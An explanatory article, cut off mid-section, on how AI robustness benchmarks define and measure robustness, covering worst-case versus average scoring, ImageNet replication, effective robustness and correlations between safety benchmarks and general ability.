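# Robustness claims in AI benchmarks: why benchmarks differ in how well they measure robustness

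## What a robustness claim says and how a benchmark tests it

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, and its makers offer the score as a measure of some wider ability. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. A program checks each final answer against the correct one, and researchers use the share of correct answers as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

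Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance under a stated set of changes to its inputs or conditions. A robustness benchmark tests this by adding a second step, in which the system faces the same tasks, or tasks of the same kind, under altered conditions. For example, the benchmark may add artificial fog to photographs, reword questions, or include messages that an attacker wrote to make the system fail.

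The word "stated" matters because researchers have used "robustness" to mean different things. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) collects definitions from several fields. In computer vision alone, the word has meant accuracy on a held-out test set, on pictures from a new domain or on corrupted pictures, as well as resistance to attack. A European standard for neural networks requires steady performance under any circumstances, which no finite test could show.

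### What a complete claim contains

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, break the idea into a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes that count, and a tolerance. In symbols, the target *T* is robust to the modifier *M* if

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d(T,\; T_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha$$

For a model that detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays, *T* is the model's accuracy, *M* is the make of X-ray machine, $D_M$ is the list of machines hospitals might use, and $do(M)=m$ means that someone switches to machine *m*. The function *d* measures how much accuracy changes, and α is the largest change the hospital will accept.

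Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) give nearly the same list for auditing in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. For a benchmark, the list is the system, the task, the set of changes and the tolerated loss. "This classifier is robust" specifies only the system, whereas "Version 2 of this classifier, labelling the standard test photographs, loses at most five percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise of severity 1 to 3" specifies all four and could be proved wrong.

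Naming the system that a robustness claim covers takes care, because a commercial product may combine a model with filters, tools and databases. Failures can come from the way these parts interact, so a result for the model alone may not hold for the product.

The task has to come with a measure of success. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. The filter should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it blocks some harmless videos, while the detector may raise false alarms as long as it catches most thieves. A change in lighting could ruin performance on one of these measures without affecting the other. Some tests measure consistency instead of correctness. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced the image benchmark ImageNet-C, also defines a measure of how often a classifier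 gives the same answer before and after a small change. A classifier that labels every picture "dog" gets a perfect score on this measure. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes stability of output from resistance to the worst attack.

Evidence that a model is robust to one kind of change does not establish that it is robust to others. Under Owotogbe and colleagues' definition, a test with Gaussian noise supports a claim only about Gaussian noise, so claims about blur or fog need separate tests.

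The acceptable loss of accuracy depends on the stakes (a hospital will accept less than a spam filter's owner) and on how the loss is measured. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. An agent that falls from 40% to 38% scores 0.95. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.90, so it counts as less robust even though it still completes more than twice as many tasks. Judging the agents by a minimum accuracy under changed conditions would reverse the ranking. Either measure is defensible, but a minimum also rewards general ability. This makes robustness harder to isolate, because models that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too (a pattern known as accuracy on the line).

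Incomplete claims also appear in law. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. As Tamponi and colleagues note, the article gives no metrics or thresholds and leaves them to technical standards that are still in preparation.

### Four kinds of change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives later. Developers commonly split one collection of data at random into training and test sets. Test items from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and items from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). The two are harder to distinguish for language models because their training data includes much of the web.

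A *natural distribution shift* is one that nobody designed. Freiesleben and Grote describe a system for grading diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor lighting. Such cases are as realistic as a test can get, but real shifts tend to change several things at once, such as the lighting, the camera and the patients, so a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it.

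An *artificial corruption* is a distortion that the designer applies to an item without changing its correct answer. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies six types to text, including keyboard typos and character substitutions. The designer knows exactly what changed, but real cameras and typists may not produce the same distortions.

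*Rewording* changes the expression and keeps the meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". For agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, they include similar changes in the tools, such as a database returning its fields in a different order or a parameter getting a new name. *Brittlebench* (2026) measures the drop from the original prompt to the worst variant in each group and finds that it is about as large in commercial frontier models as in open-weight ones, even though the frontier models score higher on average. *Brittlebench* also warns that a paraphrase by a language model may make a question easier, by putting it into the kind of text that models handle best.

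In a *deliberate attack*, someone searches for a change that makes the system fail. The change may be tiny and may even look like an accident. Suppose that a random typo has a 2% chance of making a model fail on a question, and that different typos succeed or fail independently. A careless typist who makes one typo per question will cause failures on about 2% of questions. An attacker who can try 100 such typos per question on the same model will cause failures on about 87% of questions, since $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$.

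Much of the literature sorts all this into only two groups, natural and adversarial. That puts ImageNet-C's computer-generated noise in the same group as the Thai clinics, which makes it easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

### Average accuracy and accuracy in the worst condition

Suppose that a benchmark has *K* conditions and that a system's accuracy in condition *k* is $a_k$. Two summaries are in common use:

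$$A_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, a_k \qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{k}\, a_k$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and setting each to $1/K$ gives the ordinary mean. The ImageNet-C paper writes the average as an expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x))=y)]$. This is the probability that the classifier *f* still gives a picture *x* its label *y* after corruption *c* is applied, averaged over pictures and then over corruptions. Ideally, the weights match how often each corruption occurs in the world. Using equal weights means assuming that all corruptions are equally common.

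Suppose an even system scores 90% in each of ten conditions, while an uneven one scores 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth. Both average 90%. A claim that accuracy never falls below 85% in any condition is true of the even system, but the uneven one misses that threshold by 85 points in its worst condition.

The even system isn't necessarily better. If the tenth condition makes up a share *p* of real use, the uneven system is right 100 × (1 − *p*) percent of the time, while the even system is right 90% of the time whatever *p* is. The uneven system is therefore ahead at *p* = 1%, where it is right 99% of the time. The two are level at *p* = 10%, and at *p* = 50% the uneven system is right only 50% of the time. So the average is informative if its weights resemble actual use and failures are equally serious in every condition. Where an opponent can choose the condition, the opponent controls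 *p*, and only the minimum is of much use.

A benchmark's list of conditions can unintentionally give some kinds of corruption more weight than others. If four of its ten conditions are types of blur, blur makes up 40% of an equal-weighted average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other.

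Sampling error also biases the minimum score downward. If the even system, whose true accuracy is 90% in every condition, answers only 100 questions per condition, each measured score has a standard error of 3 points, and the lowest of ten such scores will on average be about 85%. A reader could mistake this five-point gap for a weak spot, but it comes entirely from selecting the lowest of ten noisy scores. The gap grows with more conditions or fewer questions per condition.

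Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness is a worst-case definition because it uses "for all". A benchmark that publishes only an average, without the score for each condition, therefore doesn't test robustness in their sense.

A still stricter measure takes the minimum separately for each question, as robust accuracy under attack does. If the even system fails on a different tenth of the questions in each of the ten conditions, it answers no question correctly in all ten, and its score falls from 90% to 0%.

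*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies a rule of this kind to current models. Its 544 prompts, all easy for people, form 136 families of one original and three variants. A model solves a family only if it gets all four prompts right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but solved an average of 85.8% of families. If errors fell at random across prompts, models with those single-try accuracies would solve only 52% to 72% of families. The failures must therefore be concentrated in certain families that these models miss repeatedly, while they are close to perfect on the rest.

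Part of that drop occurs because a model can give different answers even when the prompt isn't reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call steadiness under identical conditions consistency, and distinguish it from robustness, which requires a change of conditions. The 16-answer rule tests both together. Kelly and colleagues also define a version with one try per variant, which comes closer to testing the rewording alone.

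### The parts of a robustness benchmark

Every robustness benchmark involves the choices in the table below, except that tests without an opponent have no attack.

| Part | What it does | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | Supplies the normal score for comparison | If the original questions leaked into the training data, the normal score is too high and any later drop looks like fragility |
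| Set of changes | Fixes which conditions the system must withstand | A narrow set gives a good score to a system that fails just outside it |
| Way of choosing items | Decides which questions or pictures enter the test | Items that one model got wrong put that model at a disadvantage against others |
| Attack | Searches for changes that cause failure | A weak search finds few failures even in a fragile system |
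| Grader | Marks each answer right or wrong, or each attack successful or not | Marking errors pass into the score as if they were the system's behaviour |
| Rule for combining scores | Turns many results into one number | An average can stay high while the system fails completely in one condition |

These faults can bias results in opposite directions. A leaked reference set makes a system look more fragile than it is, and a weak attack makes it look more robust. A benchmark with both faults could produce a plausible number by accident.

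### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The term comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly and compare it with the score. Nobody can observe robustness directly either. A benchmark can give the same score on every run and still measure something else, or only part of robustness. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a logic puzzle that also requires the answer in a complicated format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong loses the point. The same flaw would do more harm in a robustness test, because if the reworded prompts happened to state the format less clearly than the originals, the benchmark would count a formatting problem as a failure to cope with rewording.

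One way to check what a benchmark measures is to see whether it agrees with other benchmarks that have the same label. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Among benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, correlations between tests with the same label were often near zero or negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

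Robustness was not one of the eleven concepts in that study, so its result applies to robustness only by analogy. Weak agreement also does not necessarily mean that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues note that a safety concept may have several dimensions. That seems even more likely for robustness, since there is no obvious reason why a model that can handle typos should also resist a determined attacker. But if the dimensions are separate, a single "robustness score" that adds them up has no clear meaning.

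*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how benchmark makers deal with such problems. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small language model, cut these to 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read those papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered the same questions about each: what it set out to measure, which tasks and metric it used, and what its authors concluded.

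Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, notes that the reported differences aren't necessarily noise, but many papers lack the analysis needed to tell. This matters particularly for robustness because a robustness result is usually a difference between two scores, each with its own margin of error. For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. Without error bars, a reader can't tell whether a three-point drop under rewording is real or due to chance. Practice may have improved since 2024, the last year the review covers. Kelly and colleagues, for example, give confidence intervals.

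The review by Bean and colleagues is less conclusive about definitions than its headline numbers make it seem. It names robustness, along with safety, as an abstract and complex phenomenon that needs strong construct validity, but it gives no separate figures for robustness benchmarks. Across all 445 benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The main text classes 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The appendix counts 225 answers of "contested" and 203 of "widely agreed", which would put the contested share nearer 53%, but either count is about half. The review's advice to pick a definition, say what it leaves out, and measure the components separately fits robustness well.

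The reviewers often disagreed on these questions when two of them independently coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers. They agreed 49% of the time on whether a concept was contested and 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its concept at all. On the second question, two people who each answered "yes" at random for 78% of papers would agree about 66% of the time, so the 78.2% figure is uncertain. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, since a confidence interval is either in a paper or not, though the appendix lists no agreement rate for that question.

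## Separating robustness from general accuracy

A model can score well on unfamiliar data because the change in data barely lowers its accuracy, or because it is more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two hypothetical classifiers. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while the second scores 90% and 76%. Ranked by accuracy on the shifted test alone, the second is one point ahead, even though the shift lowers its accuracy by 14 points and the first's by only 5.

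Comparing drops in accuracy separates robustness from general accuracy only if strong and weak models normally lose about the same amount. They usually don't, and the evidence comes from an attempt to recreate the ImageNet test set.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate pictures from Flickr, as the original makers had, and kept to uploads from a similar period. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 pictures and picked the ones showing a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it became its "selection frequency". The researchers then drew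 ten pictures per class, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. They also rebuilt the test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models' ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

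| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. The results also count against a more worrying explanation, that years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular pictures in the old test. If that were so, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test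 went with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues note that this doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

Their explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. To show how much that can matter, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they used the ten pictures per class that workers had picked most often, and 3.2 points lower when they used pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked. On the set with matched frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same website, so someone could have reported anything from a small gain to a serious failure by changing one step in how the pictures were chosen.

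*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) also explains a flaw in the matching step, using two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and match the rigged ones by luck. Similarly, a score from ten workers is only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The Flickr pool probably held more unclear pictures than ImageNet, which people had already filtered, so a high score was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one.

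Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one, although the original measurements had put the new test slightly ahead. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Roughly two thirds of the apparent fragility therefore came from a mismatch in difficulty. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which humans classified both sets about equally well, so a picture that fewer online workers select can still be recognisable to a careful labeller.

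The raw drop in accuracy on new test items depends on how hard those items are and on the model's original accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the drop shrank from 12.5 points for the weakest model that Recht and colleagues list to 2.9 for the strongest. A benchmark that ranked models by the size of their drop would still mostly rank them by general accuracy.

### How far the line holds

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this regularity extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Both axes used a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for on that scale.

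| Training data | What changes in the OOD test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |
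| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line and hardly ever off it. Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ, that each model has a skill *s*, and that the model labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on that test is

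$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is therefore a straight-line function of skill. This is true of both the old test and the new one, so plotting the two accuracies against each other on this scale also gives a straight line. Harder pictures raise μ and lower every model's score without changing the models' ranking. This result assumes that one number describes each model's skill and that the same pictures are hard for all models.

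The assumption fails badly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to test whether models can detect tumour in a patch. The OOD images come from a hospital not in the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

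Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is a milder exception. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In the wildlife data, the correlation weakened when they changed the split between training and test sets. Researchers therefore need to check for a line with each pair of tests. A very tight line may be a sign of a badly chosen test, but it still gives a baseline for judging individual models.

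### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would predict:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)$$

The prediction β comes from a line fitted to baseline models, meaning ordinary models that nobody trained specifically for robustness. The fit uses the logit scale, a close relative of the probit scale:

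$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The fraction *x*/(1 − *x*) is the odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 80% means four right answers for every wrong one, so the odds are 4.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shift halves the baseline models' odds of a correct answer (*w* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2), and that we compare two new models with this baseline.

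| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| ID odds | 4 | 9 |
| Predicted OOD odds | 2 | 4.5 |
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 66.7% | 81.8% |
| Actual OOD accuracy | 72% | 79% |
| Effective robustness | +5.3 points | −2.8 points |

Model B has a higher OOD score than Model A but lower effective robustness. B lost 11 points, while an ordinary model as accurate as B would have lost 8.2. A lost 8 points, while an ordinary model as accurate as A would have lost 13.3.

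Model A also has the smaller raw drop, but comparing drops, or the share of its score that each model keeps, can mislead when models are exactly on the line. On the same invented baseline, a model with 80% ID accuracy falls to 66.7% and keeps 83% of its score, while one with 90% falls to 81.8% and keeps 91%. Neither has any effective robustness, yet the more accurate model looks more robust on both measures. The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents would have this problem wherever such a line holds.

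Effective robustness alone isn't enough to choose between models, because Model B still labels more of the shifted pictures correctly. A training method could also raise effective robustness by lowering ID accuracy, which lowers the predicted OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy of a model trained with the method minus that of the same model trained without it. The two measures can differ sharply. Models trained to resist tiny pixel changes designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test built from neighbouring video frames. Among those with the common ResNet-50 design, the average relative robustness on that test was −8.5 points, which means the training had lowered their accuracy.

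Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most methods claimed to improve robustness gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, but its gains on rebuilt or newly collected test sets were small. The best of the highly accurate models scored about 1 to 2 points above the trend line's prediction, and one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below it.

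### The choice of reference test

The definition depends on agreement about which test is in-distribution. Such agreement was reasonable to assume when nearly all models were trained on ImageNet's pictures. It became doubtful with CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with captions from the web. CLIP can classify pictures "zero-shot", by matching them to written class names without any training on ImageNet's labels. Zero-shot CLIP models had shown exceptional effective robustness when it was measured against ImageNet accuracy.

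*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures. With ImageNet as the reference test, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models. With the same models and OOD test but a reference test made from YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models. A model does relatively poorly on a reference test that doesn't resemble its training data, so the line predicts a low OOD score for it, and an unremarkable OOD score looks like a gain in robustness.

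Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both reference tests at once:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

Here *x* and *y* are the model's accuracies on the two tests, so the fit is a plane instead of a line. Averaged over four OOD tests, the effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77. For CLIP models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned web pictures, it fell from 5.96 points to zero. The plane also predicted OOD accuracy much better than the line did. On ImageNet-R, one of the OOD tests, R² for the comparison with LAION models rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

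The plane could absorb a real difference in robustness between the two groups, because the second reference score helps to reveal which data a model came from. Two results bear on this. Shi and colleagues tried the plane on downloaded CLIP models that weren't used to fit it, and the average for those trained on LAION fell from 22.59 points to 1.30. The advantage didn't disappear on every test, since 7.49 points remained on ImageNet-R and were offset in the average by small negative values elsewhere. The plane also doesn't reduce every model's average to zero. Models made by blending a CLIP model's weights from before and after fine-tuning kept an average of 4.68 points, though the researchers draw no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as such a model's training distribution.

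The method needs a reference test for each training source, so it can't be used on models whose makers keep their training data private. It also can't show whether the OOD tests were unfamiliar to CLIP, whose training data may have included similar images. It doesn't measure whether a model is useful for a particular task, which a buyer might want to know, since a CLIP model that labels sketches well is useful for that task whether or not its reference scores predicted its accuracy.

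### Comparing safety benchmarks with general ability

An in-distribution (ID) test is hard to define for language models because their training data is often secret and covers much of the web. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses a measure of general ability instead. Its method evaluates benchmarks rather than individual models, as effective robustness does. The title is the paper's term for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

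They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models. This component captured 70.8% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. For each safety benchmark, they then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

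For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher score always means a more robust model.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 0.979 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool earlier language models | 0.815 |
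| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions, with word changes tuned against newer models | 0.458 |
| GCG | Harmful requests with a suffix found by gradient search | −0.284 |
| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.314 |
| PGD | Pictures with small pixel changes found by gradient search | −0.418 |
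| TAP | Harmful requests that an attacking model refined step by step | −0.428 |

The benchmarks don't divide as cleanly as Ren and colleagues describe, into static tests that track ability and dynamic attacks that don't. Their three jailbreak sets were transfer sets, with prompts prepared in advance, and people wrote one of the sets without any automated search. The static test AdvGLUE contains changes that a search had optimised against older models. Of the eight, PGD best fits the description of a search run afresh on each system.

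For the language tests, what counts as success may matter more. A model passes AdvGLUE by answering a language question correctly, but passes a jailbreak test by withholding an answer. Ren and colleagues report that the ordinary versions of the AdvGLUE questions already had a correlation of 0.617 with ability, so most of the 0.655 correlation was present before the questions were altered. A difference in what counts as success can't explain the image results, since ImageNet-A and PGD both require a correct label. The choice of models may have contributed to those results. All 63 classifiers were trained against hostile pixel changes. Such training often reduces ordinary accuracy, and that trade-off would produce a negative correlation.

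### What the correlation can support

Rank correlations don't show that ANLI measures only ability or that the jailbreak tests measure something separate. The rebuilt ImageNet test ranks models almost exactly as the old one does, but models score more than ten points lower on it. A rank correlation misses this drop because it ignores how high the scores are. Robustness and ability could also be different properties that improve together, for example because more varied training data helps both.

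The range of models matters too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* cautions that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which pushes correlations up. The chat models in *Safetywashing* ran from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024. For an ordinary (Pearson) correlation *r*, with a straight-line relation and even scatter, narrowing the spread of ability to a fraction *u* of its original size gives

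$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.815 and *u* = 1/3, the result is 0.42. This is only a rough guide because the figure for ANLI is a rank correlation. But a benchmark that mostly tracks ability across all models could still separate the few similar models a buyer is choosing between.

A low correlation proves even less, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. With only 26 models, a Spearman correlation has to be about 0.39 away from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlations for GCG and human jailbreaks don't reach that threshold, and the one for TAP barely does.

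The study closest to a replication on newer models supports this caution. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents. They measured ability more narrowly, by combining MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU, but that doesn't make it a clean measure of safety judgement, because a model that labels every record safe gets a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records and so doesn't reward labelling everything safe, had a correlation of 0.71.

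AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score in the main comparison of 18 models but the second-lowest GPQA score, so some of its apparent safety may come from being unable to complete the tasks.

These correlations also changed a lot depending on which models were included. The correlation of 0.16 had been 0.85 among the first nine models. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 among 18. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and ability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across a larger panel of 41, whereas all three jailbreak sets in *Safetywashing* gave negative correlations. These results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and models differed, but even the sign of the relationship remains unsettled.

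Wang and colleagues also checked whether two tests of the same property still agree after ability is removed. This can show that the tests share something besides ability, which a raw correlation with ability cannot. They ranked the models on each test, subtracted what the ability ranking predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test still had a correlation of 0.72, though the interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests count compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence of a shared property narrower than "safety".

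### The case for ordinary benchmarks

If models keep the same ranking when the data changes, someone who only wants the best available model may not need a robustness benchmark. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that model rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore considers rankings, more than scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks.

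Hardt's most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures meant to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This supports using ImageNet to choose which design to train. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the models were trained on the new dataset before they were tested. Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test measures robustness more directly, because they tested classifiers on new pictures without retraining them.

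Even a stable ranking can't show that any model is good enough. A hospital that will accept a loss of five points needs to know the score under its own conditions, because even the top-ranked model may lose more than that. The old benchmark also can't show whether its ranking will hold under new conditions. On Camelyon17 the ranking would not have held, and the only way to find out was to test on images from another hospital.

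Hardt doesn't extend the argument to today's language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt sees benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable. Part of the problem comes from combining many tasks into one ranking. In *Inherent Trade-Offs Between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) found that such rankings are highly unstable under changes that shouldn't matter. For example, Hardt's essay says that adding weak models can reorder the leaders.

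Adding models to a comparison can reverse the order of two models' average ranks. In a hypothetical comparison, model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A has the better average rank. If two weak models are added that come last on those two tasks but place between B and A on the third, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4 (an average of 2), while B's remain 2, 2 and 1 (an average of about 1.67). B now leads, although neither model has changed. The same could happen in a robustness benchmark that averages ranks over several kinds of corruption.

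The other difficulty is that some models have seen much more material resembling the test than others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) give every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before testing it, and rankings that had contradicted one another become more consistent. This compares how well the models could perform with equal preparation. But a robustness claim usually concerns a finished system, and fine-tuning that system on the test's own task would remove some of the unfamiliarity that the test relies on to measure robustness.

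## Which changes the test includes

How unfamiliar a test is depends on which changes its makers include. These changes are a sample of what a system could encounter in use, but a benchmark's name usually suggests a much wider range. ImageNet-C, for example, is a benchmark of "common corruptions" but includes only fifteen types.

Benchmark makers tend to choose distortions that are easy to program, or shifts for which someone has already collected data. Because they don't pick these changes at random, they can't calculate how far their results are likely to be from the truth, as a pollster who picks people at random can. Testing on more pictures makes the score in each condition more precise, but it can't make up for conditions the benchmark leaves out.

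### What three benchmarks include

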